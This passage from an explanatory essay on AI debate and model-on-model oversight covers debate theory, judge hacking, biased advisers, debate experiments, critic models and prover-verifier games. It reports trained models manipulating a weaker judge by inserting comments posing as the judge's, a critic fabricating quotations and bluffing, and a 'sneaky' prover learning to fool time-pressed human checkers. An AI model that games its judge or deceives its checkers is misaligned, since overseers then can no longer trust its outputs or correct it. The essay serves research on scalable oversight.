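Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. Alice picks one and says his figure is too low. In a simplified protocol where the truth comes out at once, she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, which is zero. To do better, she would have to know which subclaim is false, but she has made the flaw impossible to find.

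The proof shows that Bob can always produce probabilities that Alice can hardly improve on, using not too much more computation than she does. However, his computation grows roughly as 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion, so Alice must split each claim into only a few subclaims at a time.

Bob could also abuse his position. Suppose Alice has a sound argument with fifty steps, all of them necessary. Bob says that one step is false but he can't tell which, so he gives each a 98% probability of being true. If he is right, the conclusion certainly fails. Alice knows that every step is true, but whichever one she picks, she can show only that his estimate was off by two percentage points.

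Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *stability*, which means that small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims can make only small changes to the probability of the conclusion. The largest possible ratio of the change in the conclusion to the change in the subclaims is called ρ. Their example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 40 out of 60 do. To destroy the majority, somebody would have to discredit ten of the 40. That would lower the average probability of the 40 subclaims by 25 points and the conclusion's probability by 100, so ρ is 4. For the fifty-step argument, ρ is 50.

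The theorem guarantees an honest prover with a stable argument an average score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels of splitting. With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 for the drug studies and 1/6,250,000 for an argument with a ρ of 50 at every level. Training would have to detect a difference that small amid the noise, so long chains of indispensable steps look like a poor fit for this method even where the theorem covers them.

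Without stability, the protocol may reject sound arguments, but an honest Bob can still beat false ones on average, so it at least errs on the safe side. For computer code, the practical advice is to supply so many tests that no single one decides the outcome. A mathematical proof in which every line is essential would be harder to adapt. In July 2026 an expanded team published a corrected version of the main theorem because the original definition of stability did not support the proof.

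### A judge with a blind spot

All these results depend on the judge ruling correctly on the last small claim, apart from random variation. In the primes example, the judge might believe that 91 is prime but be right about every other number up to 100. Alice could then claim that there are 26 primes, counting 91 as the extra one. Even if Bob argues correctly and narrows the dispute to 91, the judge will rule for Alice. She can win this way every time, even though the judge is 99% accurate. If the judge instead made a random error in one ruling out of a hundred, the same lie would succeed in only one debate out of a hundred.

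Researchers call winning in this way *judge hacking*. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Voudouris and colleagues (2026) have shown that systematic errors by the judge can let dishonest debaters win. Voudouris and colleagues also argue that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. For example, a majority vote among three jurors would reject a dishonest debater's claim that 91 is prime if only one juror believed it, but not if all three had learned it from the same misprinted table.

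Irving and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. They point to *belief bias*, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion, and say that debate should work once judges are above some threshold of quality. The example with 91 suggests that no simple percentage can express that threshold, because a clever opponent's success depends on where the judge's errors are and hardly at all on how many there are. Human judges do have weak points to exploit. In 121 of 196 trials in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), they sided with a debater who used a biased argument. A judge also has to check what the debaters say. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found no benefit from debate where the judges merely summarised the critic's objections, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

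### Learning from the verdicts

Random errors seem less worrying. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out what someone would have to show before relying on debate, says they should average out during training. Work by Lechner and colleagues (November 2026) gives some reason to doubt this.

Lechner and colleagues point out that earlier theorems assume the debaters already know how the judge will rule, whereas in training the debaters have to find out. In their model, a Proposer answers a series of questions and a Responder argues against each answer. The judge gives a verdict on each debate, and nobody tells the debaters the right answer. The researchers count how many wrong answers the Proposer gives across the series.

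They first show that how the debaters keep score matters. A Responder that tries to minimise its worst-case losses has no reason to prefer one reply to another, because in the worst case the Proposer is always right and every reply loses. It may therefore make feeble objections. In one of their examples, the Proposer can then settle on a wrong answer that nobody ever refutes. The Proposer loses at most one and a half debates on average, yet at least a quarter of its answers are wrong, however long training lasts. The remedy is to count a defeat against the Responder only if it could have won. In the same example, this reduces the expected total number of wrong answers to one and a half.

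Better scoring does not always solve the problem. In another example, competing debaters with the better scoring can still be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Almost all the right answers are known from the start, but the debaters must guess which of two arguments for them the judge will accept. A debater that cares only about verdicts therefore draws the wrong conclusion about its answers when it loses.

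Wrong verdicts do more damage than wrong labels in ordinary machine learning, where each wrong label causes roughly one extra mistake in the long run. Let d be the number of mistakes that the best learner would make with a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to k times d, even when the debaters cooperate. With a d of 20, a hundred wrong verdicts would cause thousands of mistakes, give or take a constant factor. This is a worst case, in which the wrong verdicts fall where they do the most harm. But in another of their examples the errors are random, and every learner still makes at least one and a half mistakes per wrong verdict. Whether random errors average out seems to depend on the problem.

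### Advisers with opposite biases

Debate needs a judge who can rule correctly on some last small point. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, instead consider a user who consults several AI advisers, none of them fully aligned with her. They assume that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs comes close to her own payoff in every case, though nobody needs to know the weights.

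Suppose a water utility manager has to choose between replacing an old main and patching it. The main has a 30% chance of being rotten, in which case she should replace it. A correct decision is worth 10 to her and a wrong one is worth nothing. She has two advisers who share her aims, but one also gains 12 whenever she replaces the main, while the other loses 12.

| Outcome | Manager | Adviser who favours replacing | Adviser who favours patching |
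|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten, replaced | 10 | 22 | −2 |
| Rotten, patched | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound, replaced | 0 | 12 | −12 |
| Sound, patched | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In each row, the manager's payoff is the average of the two advisers' payoffs, so the condition holds exactly. Yet one adviser always wants the main replaced and the other always wants it patched.

With no advice, the manager patches the main and gets 7 on average. Now suppose she hears only from the adviser who favours replacing, and she knows how it decides what to report. It reports "rotten" whenever the main is rotten, and also in three sevenths of the cases where the main is sound. She then hears "rotten" 60% of the time, and half of those reports are true. When she hears it, replacing is exactly as good a bet as patching, so assume she replaces. Her average is still 7, so the advice has not helped her. The figures come from a well-known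 example in the economics of persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who gets 60% of defendants convicted by a rational judge who knows that only 30% are guilty.

Now suppose the manager hears from both advisers. If she knew the truth, she would replace the main exactly when it was rotten, which would be worth an average of 10 to her, 13.6 to the adviser who favours replacing and 6.4 to the one who favours patching. Either adviser can secure this result by reporting truthfully, whatever the other says. In an equilibrium, neither adviser can gain by changing its own reports while the other's stay the same, so each must be getting at least that much. The manager gets the average of the two advisers' payoffs, so she gets at least 10, which is also the most she can get. Every equilibrium therefore leads her to the right decision. The misleading scheme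 is not an equilibrium because it would give the adviser who favours patching an average of −0.2, and that adviser could get 6.4 by telling the truth.

Biases of different sizes can also cancel. A bonus of 12 and a penalty of 9 do so with weights of three sevenths and four sevenths. If the best mix is off by at most ε in every case, the same reasoning shows that the manager loses at most 2ε. Collina and colleagues prove a general version for conversations with several rounds, in which the user may have information of her own. They also obtain nearly optimal results for a user who merely chooses better options more often than worse ones, and for one who tries out the advisers for a while and then keeps the best.

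The manager in this example never checks an argument, which makes the result attractive for problems too complicated for debate. But she needs to know how each adviser's reports relate to the facts, which is a lot to know about a black box. At least one adviser must also be able to convey the truth convincingly whenever it would gain by doing so. And the proof covers only what each adviser could gain by acting alone, so it gives no protection against advisers who collude.

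### Advisers who lean the same way

If both advisers get the bonus of 12 for replacing, every weighted average of their interests contains that bonus, so no mix matches the manager's interests. Both can stick to the misleading scheme, which is worth 14.2 to each of them, against 13.6 for the truth. The manager again gets 7, and ten such advisers would leave her no better off. An honest outcome is still possible, because neither adviser could undo a truthful report by the other, but neither has a reason to report truthfully.

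The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a second adviser with a milder version of the first's bias can be enough. Suppose the second adviser's bonus for replacing is only 4. It is still biased in the same direction as the first, and no mix of the two matches the manager's interests. But it prefers patching a sound main to replacing one, by 10 to 4. It gets 11.2 from the truth and 9.4 from the scheme, so it exposes the scheme.

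When all the advisers share a bias, even the number of advisers can matter. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses agents that each mainly want the human to choose the answer they support, but slightly prefer the human to be wrong. The agents commit to one of two answers in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, and then argue. The answer with more supporters wins, and a tie goes to the true answer because it is slightly easier to argue for. The winning side shares the credit.

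With two agents, both tell the truth, because if the first lied, the second could tell the truth, win the tie and take all the credit. With three agents, all of them lie. If the first two disagree, the third decides the result and shares the credit with one other agent either way, so its slight malice leads it to lie. The second agent can foresee this and lies if the first tells the truth, so the first lies as well. Agents in larger even-numbered groups also tell the truth, and those in larger odd-numbered groups lie. This pattern reverses if the agents are slightly benevolent and the truth is harder to argue for. Someone who cannot measure such small preferences therefore cannot tell whether adding a third machine would improve the decision or make it worse.

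## What have experiments with debating models found?

Experimenters cannot count on the perfect debaters and reliable judges that the proofs assume, so they use the models and people available. They usually take questions whose answers they already know, have two models argue in front of a judge who knows less, and count how often the judge chooses the right answer.

Early results depended largely on whether the debaters could see something that the judge could not. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people argue about hard reading questions, and one or two rounds of argument did not make the judges significantly more accurate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters who had read a story hidden from the judge and could quote short passages from it. Judges picked the right one of two answers 84% of the time after a debate, compared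 with 74% after hearing a single advocate, but this advantage disappeared when GPT-4 argued instead of people. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) restored the advantage with model debaters by generating sixteen versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. Their human judges scored 88% after a debate, 78% after hearing one advocate and 60% with no help. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested nine tasks with models as judges. The judges were more accurate with debate than with a single advocate on all nine, but they were clearly more accurate than judges answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see.

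The single advocate is called a consultant, and *consultancy* has become the standard comparison for debate. The experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%. Michael and colleagues designed this to imitate the worst case of training on human ratings, in which raters cannot tell true answers from false ones and reward whatever sounds convincing. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive.

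Beating consultancy is therefore a modest result, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that an opponent limits the harm a dishonest adviser can do, but the judge might have done just as well without hearing any arguments. They also tested a fairer version, *open consultancy*, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Judges believed the consultant just as readily when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. With an opponent present, they accepted wrong choices much less often and right choices slightly less often.

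### People and models as judges

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported tests in which 507 people and eight models acted as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned such flights and so constrained an existing market. The false one is that it supported exploratory research and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair, with three turns of at most 100 words. In the simplest version, each person chose one of the two statements, read one debate about them and chose again.

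The share of these people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among people who heard a consultant instead, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although they became more confident.

These two results are closer than they look. The judges who read a debate happened to start with accuracy ten points below that of the judges who heard a consultant. When a group starts below 50% on a choice between two statements, even random changes of mind push its accuracy up towards 50%. After the sessions, the groups were nine points apart, a gap that chance could easily produce with roughly a hundred people in each group. The judges who read a debate were still wrong on more than two questions in five.

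More confident judges were right more often. Of all the people who judged a debate on their own or before a group discussion, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy by only one percentage point and left 27.6% of the verdicts. An organisation that acted only on confident verdicts would make fewer mistakes, but in most cases it would have no verdict to act on.

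The models gave no such consistent result. The table shows how often each judge chose the true statement when the researchers had not told it what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
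| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models listed, only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, are statistically significant. Most of the models could already answer most of the factual questions correctly, so a debate could correct few of their answers and might change some right answers to wrong ones.

Carro and colleagues prompted models to hold a mistaken view of the topic so that they would start out wrong. After debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the prompt told the model both to answer as somebody with that view and to revise the view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that keeps the mistaken view may just be following the first instruction.

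The researchers also sorted the human judges into groups after the fact and counted their votes, giving more weight to the votes of confident people. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best human result in the study. A simple majority vote reached 62.5%. Talking the debate over in small groups for three to ten minutes did not improve accuracy, as people were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after.

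Panels made up of copies of one model gained little from discussion. The accuracy of a weighted vote among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 52.5% to 55.3%, a difference that could be due to chance, and a vote among seven copies went from 63.1% to 62.1%. Making three copies reach a consensus reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so extra copies add little. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from several models, which improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. But those judges also had different personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

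### When a critic helps

Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so one always had to defend a falsehood, but Elasky and colleagues let the models say what they thought. In their May 2026 experiments, a strong model proposed an answer, a second copy of it said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the answer was right. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from examples and applying it to a new grid. They compared this method with open consultancy, which also doesn't require a model to argue against its own view.

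The score averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything does badly. Debate raised the score for three of the five pairs of models.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checks for itself: consultancy | Judge checks for itself: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grids | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
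| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem instead of relying on what the speakers said.

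Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. One is that the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairs that gained nothing, one critic was only 0.7 points ahead of the unaided judge and the other was slightly behind, so the judge had nothing to learn from either. Every debater in the study was better at checking answers than at producing them, a gap that theorists often hope will make debate work. But this was also true where debate failed, so it doesn't explain the split.

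The judge also has to check what the critic claims. If the critic says that a program gives the wrong output when the list is empty, the judge can trace the program with an empty list, or it can just summarise the proposer's and critic's positions and pick a side. The smaller gpt-oss model mostly picked a side this way once it had a critic, and the share of its correct verdicts that rested on its own checking fell from 82% to 31%.

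Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show which one matters more, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule. In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal rewrote their findings as *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which adds mathematics problems and describes the dividing line as a minimum level of ability in the judge. That could be a simpler name for the same thing, because more capable judges probably also check more.

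One critique did nearly as well as a full debate. For the three pairs that benefited, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who also read the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. The critic helps mainly by pointing out a possible fault. Once a judge has been given the empty list as an input, they can settle the matter by tracing the program, and further argument gives them nothing more to check. If they ignore the first objection, they will probably ignore the rebuttal too.

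However, the critic in this experiment had no incentive to mislead anyone. It was free to agree with the proposer, and most of its mistakes were approving wrong answers rather than inventing faults. In the three successful pairs, the judges' scores were within three points of the critic's own, so simply asking the critic would have worked about as well. A judge is needed because the critic may be untrustworthy, but these critics were mostly trying to get the answer right.

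### Training models to win

A critic trained to win has an incentive to mislead. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on questions about a text the judge could not see, and found that the judge became more accurate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate can prevent reward hacking on problems where the judge sees everything. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training.

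In their set-up, Alice writes a solution and Bob, the same model with different instructions, criticises it. The judge gives eight separate verdicts. If six favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to monitor the experiment, not to set the rewards.

Without Bob, Alice first got better at mathematics and then at manipulating the judge. She began to add comments to her solutions that read as if the judge or a critic had written them. Thirty per cent of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

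With Bob, Alice's accuracy rose more slowly and then held steady. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the team trained her on the correct answers. Debate recovered 45% of the accuracy lost by using a weak judge instead of an answer key (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points). The steadiness is more useful than the higher peak because, on a task with no answer key, developers would not know when accuracy had peaked and so could not stop training at that point.

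Some of the steadiness may come from gentler training. For debate, the team made each adjustment to the model's weights a quarter as large, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. So at any given step, she had had less practice at fooling the judge. This could explain a delay in the hacking more easily than a higher peak.

Bob was harder to control. In early runs with no limit on length, his critiques grew longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that without some such restriction, debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default.

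The limit did not make Bob honest, either. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but he was rewarded only when Alice lost, and by the end he rarely conceded. He pointed out steps she had skipped, but also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

Bob behaved worse when the team weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its reply to under fifty words. He made up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the question. With this judge, letting Alice reply raised her accuracy nearly to the level she reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference, much as Elasky and colleagues found. Plausibly, a rebuttal is useful when the critic bluffs and the judge cannot detect it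 alone. This isn't very reassuring, because Alice's rebuttals also relied on capital letters and accusations.

Another test rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the right verdict, whether by attacking Alice's solution or supporting it. Bob improved slowly, although the model could learn to classify solutions accurately when trained only for that task. Identifying correct solutions was evidently easier for Bob than convincing this judge.

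Wells and colleagues (2026) had less success in preventing judge hacking. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, that experiment also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge, and the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The proposer's answers still became more accurate. This is possible because a judge that rejects far too many solutions still favours right answers if it rejects wrong ones even more often. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point out that the model in the experiment by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of its problems when training began, so it had less to learn about mathematics.

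Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated debate training without changing any weights. For each of 28 problems, it generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic corrected this drop, but selecting the most damaging critiques brought almost no further gain. Rebuttals helped on programming and grid puzzles but did harm on formal proofs.

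The DeepMind team found the opposite in its preliminary runs, where a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. The difference in method may explain this. Training lets a model learn, over thousands of problems, which tricks a fixed critic always misses, whereas selecting among fifty finished solutions does not.

Experimenters have only begun to test the more elaborate protocols that theorists designed to counter obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on prover-estimator debate, using long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. Although they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, they present the outcome as a failure of incentives.

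### How weak can the judge be?

People would need these methods most when the debaters are far more capable than they are. Engels and colleagues estimated a 51.7% success rate for debate across a wide gap in ability, which is barely better than chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right in half of all debates. That baseline is much higher than in the other contests they studied, where random play almost never succeeds. As the gap widens further, the estimate for debate settles at about 50%.

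Engels and colleagues derived the curve from debates among thirteen models, with 20 questions from each of four collections. On three of the collections, judges with more general ability were right more often, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. This would be encouraging if it held for stronger debaters, since human judges are not becoming less capable. However, the strongest debater in the study was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, so the results provide little evidence about a debater far more persuasive than any human.

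Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is neither too small nor too large. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to learn much from them, and the small open models may have been too weak to follow the arguments. The human judges in their study do not fit this explanation well, because they presumably knew the least and still benefited. Carro and colleagues call the interpretation tentative, and it probably relies too heavily on a single scale of ability. People have had plenty of practice at hearing two sides of a story, but Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspect that models have little practice at judging debates because developers train them mainly to answer questions directly.

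What the judge was missing helps explain most of the disagreement between the studies. Judges who could not see a story lacked passages that a debater could quote. The people in the study by Carro and colleagues lacked facts about supersonic flight, which the debaters could tell them but nobody could verify on the spot. The successful code judges needed someone to point out the input that made the code fail. The larger models that judged claims about technology lacked very little, and debate did little for them. In each case, debate helped to the extent that it gave the judge new information the judge could use.

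The studies also measure different things. Most of the earlier ones report how often the judge is right. Training experiments also report how often the trained model is right, and one rate can rise while the other falls, as happened for Wells and colleagues. Someone who wants a verdict on tonight's valve schedule should care about the judge's accuracy. A developer who wants a model that writes sound schedules can tolerate a rather poor judge, as long as the judge's errors do not teach the model anything bad.

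### Questions with an answer key

All of these experiments use questions with known answers. The researchers needed those answers to count the judge's mistakes and to notice that Alice's accuracy was falling while her approval rose. But people who already have the answers do not need a debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues hope to use debate for tasks such as open-ended research and summaries of very long documents, and they warn that a judge may find it much harder in those tasks to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one. Specialists can agree on whether a calculation contains an error, but they often disagree about whether a research proposal rests on a bad assumption.

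Most questions with known answers are ones that somebody has solved, and a capable critic can usually find the flaw in a wrong answer to a solved question. A test built from such questions will therefore probably contain few of the obfuscated arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano, so good results on it are weak evidence that debate can handle those arguments.

The mathematics experiments may underestimate how well debate works. Their answer key covers only the final answer, and the researchers told the judge to rule on that alone. When Bob found a faulty step, the judge could not simply rule against Alice, because a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number. The judge had to work out the answer itself, which debate is supposed to spare a weak judge from doing. Counting any serious error as a defeat would be closer to the theory, but the researchers would then need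 a reliable way to mark every step.

The DeepMind team could also use the answer key to design the experiment, by comparing how different word limits affected the judge's accuracy and Alice's. A developer training a model on research plans would have no answer key, and would have to borrow the 150-word limit from mathematics or guess. The developer could still count Bob's wins, but nobody could be sure whether he was winning because he had learned to bluff or because the plans were bad.

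Some disagreements have no correct answer. The two machines that disagreed about the dam differed only in how much weight they gave to a forced move. A debate might well reveal that difference, but an experiment that marks judges right or wrong cannot show whether the board would then choose well, because there is no correct weight.

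## How else are models used to check other models?

Most systems in which one model checks another don't use debate. A critic may list the faults in an answer, a small model may learn to grade a larger model's solutions, an attacker may try to make a defender misbehave, or an auditor may question a model to find out whether something is wrong. A person, a training algorithm or the checked model itself then acts on the result.

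Only some of these models are opponents. Two models have opposed rewards if one scores by making the other fail, as Bob did with Alice in DeepMind's mathematics experiment. But a developer who owns both models sets those rewards, and can change them, switch one model off or ignore what it finds. A checker owned by somebody else, which is rare, is the nearest equivalent to Madison's departments of government, each with a will of its own.

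### Critics

Critics are hard to reward accurately because the person rating their comments may be unable to tell whether an obscure fault reported in a program is real, and won't know which faults the critic missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI dealt with this when it trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review ChatGPT's code. OpenAI paid contractors to put subtle bugs into the programs and record them. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each altered program, already knowing at least one fault that a good critique should mention. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions became the critic's reward. ChatGPT was not penalized when a critique was good, so the two models were not strictly opponents.

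CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about fifty minutes on each program. Planted bugs differ from the ones models make on their own, but on ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters also preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who had read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of supposedly flawless answers that much only 6% of the time. Part of the gap is presumably due to the critic picking out worse answers, but reviewers may also have deferred to it.

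CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. Longer critiques were more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to mention an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and giving a larger or smaller bonus for each passage criticised when choosing among them, but they did not know which setting would be best for training. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, often deleting some, wrote fuller critiques than unaided contractors and invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone.

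False alarms become a bigger problem as the programs being checked improve. Suppose a critic flags 90% of faulty programs and 10% of sound ones. If 300 programs in a thousand are faulty, it raises 340 alarms, of which 270 are real. If only 50 are faulty, it raises 140 alarms, of which 45 are real, so about two-thirds are false. The critic is as good as before, but a reviewer who has learned to expect false alarms may start to skip its warnings.

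Other critics approve almost everything. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trained a model to mark its own mathematics as it worked. After training on examples alone, the model recognised 98.8% of its right answers but only 11.4% of its wrong ones. Further training that rewarded only the answers and their format raised the share of wrong answers it recognised to 21.2%, and adding a reward for accurate criticism raised it to 42.6%. The final model marked 21% of its answers wrong, when 29% were. These averages imply that roughly four in ten of the answers it marked wrong were right.

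Software, rather than contractors, can insert simple kinds of errors. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) trained a critic with about four billion weights to notice when an answer misquotes a table. One version learned from answers in which a program had inserted four kinds of misreading, so the researchers knew which answers were wrong and the reward did not depend on raters' opinions. Few tasks have a source like the table to check answers against.

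The harm a false alarm does depends on who acts on it. A contractor can delete a bad comment, but a model asked to reconsider may abandon a correct answer. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), the bare question "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 abandon four of 20 correct answers, a small sample, while more compliant models abandoned none. Criticism of the reasoning did less harm, probably because the model can check a specific objection and reject it.

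*Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic model in two stages. In the first, the critic learns to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the second, it is rewarded when its feedback leads the author model to a correct revision, which makes it closer to an editor than to an opponent. In one example, the critic found the error after the first stage, and after the second it also suggested the change that produced the right answer.

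*ACT as Human* (2025) used models to flag doubtful labels in image collections so that people could correct them. When people make the final check, false alarms take up their time. The table shows how many correct labels each method flagged by mistake.

| Collection | Approximate size | Random choice | GPT-4o checking itself | Best checker from another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 50,000 | 4,866 | 2,805 | 2,692 |
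| Fashion | 60,000 | 9,852 | 6,395 | 6,087 |
| Cars | 8,000 | 704 | 594 | 514 |

Another model raised 4% to 13% fewer false alarms than GPT-4o did when GPT-4o checked its own work. Some of that difference may reflect a model's leniency towards work like its own. The comparison also favours the other models, because the researchers compared GPT-4o with whichever of them had performed best on each collection.

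Proofs are harder to check than labels. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system for open mathematical problems in which one model writes a proof, a critic model decides whether to accept it, and human referees assess the final result. The critic helped keep out wrong solutions on almost all the problems. On one problem, a critic that had seen the earlier exchanges accepted an incomplete solution at seven points, while a fresh critic that hadn't seen them rejected every version. Seeing the work develop apparently makes a critic more lenient.

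On another problem, the critic accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim its references did not establish. The researchers later showed the proof to GPT-5.5 Pro, which partly identified the weak point but asked only for minor revisions. It recognised how much was missing only after seeing a human solution. The critic also made the opposite mistake on a solution that the referees considered correct apart from minor revisions, which it rejected at every stage.

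### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Because a critic has to work with whatever it is given, another approach is to train the model that writes solutions to make them easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using a small verifier and two kinds of prover. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover is rewarded for writing correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover for writing incorrect ones that it accepts.

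Training happens in rounds. Suppose the first verifier never checks whether a solution has converted its units, so the sneaky prover learns to hide errors there. In the next round, the verifier learns from these wrong solutions to reject any solution that skips the conversion. The helpful prover now has to write out the conversion, or the verifier will reject its correct solution too.

During training, the helpful prover gave more right answers and the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As training went on, these people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. So the method also produces a model that is good at deceiving people who are short of time, much like the one Wen and colleagues got from ordinary reward training. Here, though, the developer knows which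 model is the deceptive one and can decline to release it.

The verifier and the sneaky prover have opposed rewards, but one developer wrote both rewards. Unlike DeepMind's debate training, prover-verifier training also needs an answer key, because all three rewards depend on which solutions are right. It can help with unsolved problems only if the clear writing learned on solved problems carries over.

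Training one model to be both correct and easy to check can make it less accurate, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. The solver stays fixed, while the translator learns to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a verifier can check. The translator must be faithful, because if it corrected a mistake, the verifier could not detect that the solver had made one. The rewards are meant to ensure that the translator does best when its translations are both faithful and checkable.

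In the experiments, the solutions became easier to read without losing accuracy, though the researchers judged readability informally and have not yet measured it with human checkers. They also concede that the division may not have been necessary, because the prover in the ordinary game had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which could account for some of the lost accuracy. Shortcuts remain a problem, as in debate, because a faithful translator may have no checkable reasoning to pass on.

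### Attackers and defenders

One model, the attacker, writes requests meant to draw a harmful answer from another, the defender. The defender should refuse these requests and still help with ordinary ones. If the attacks never change, the defender may learn to recognise those attacks and little else.

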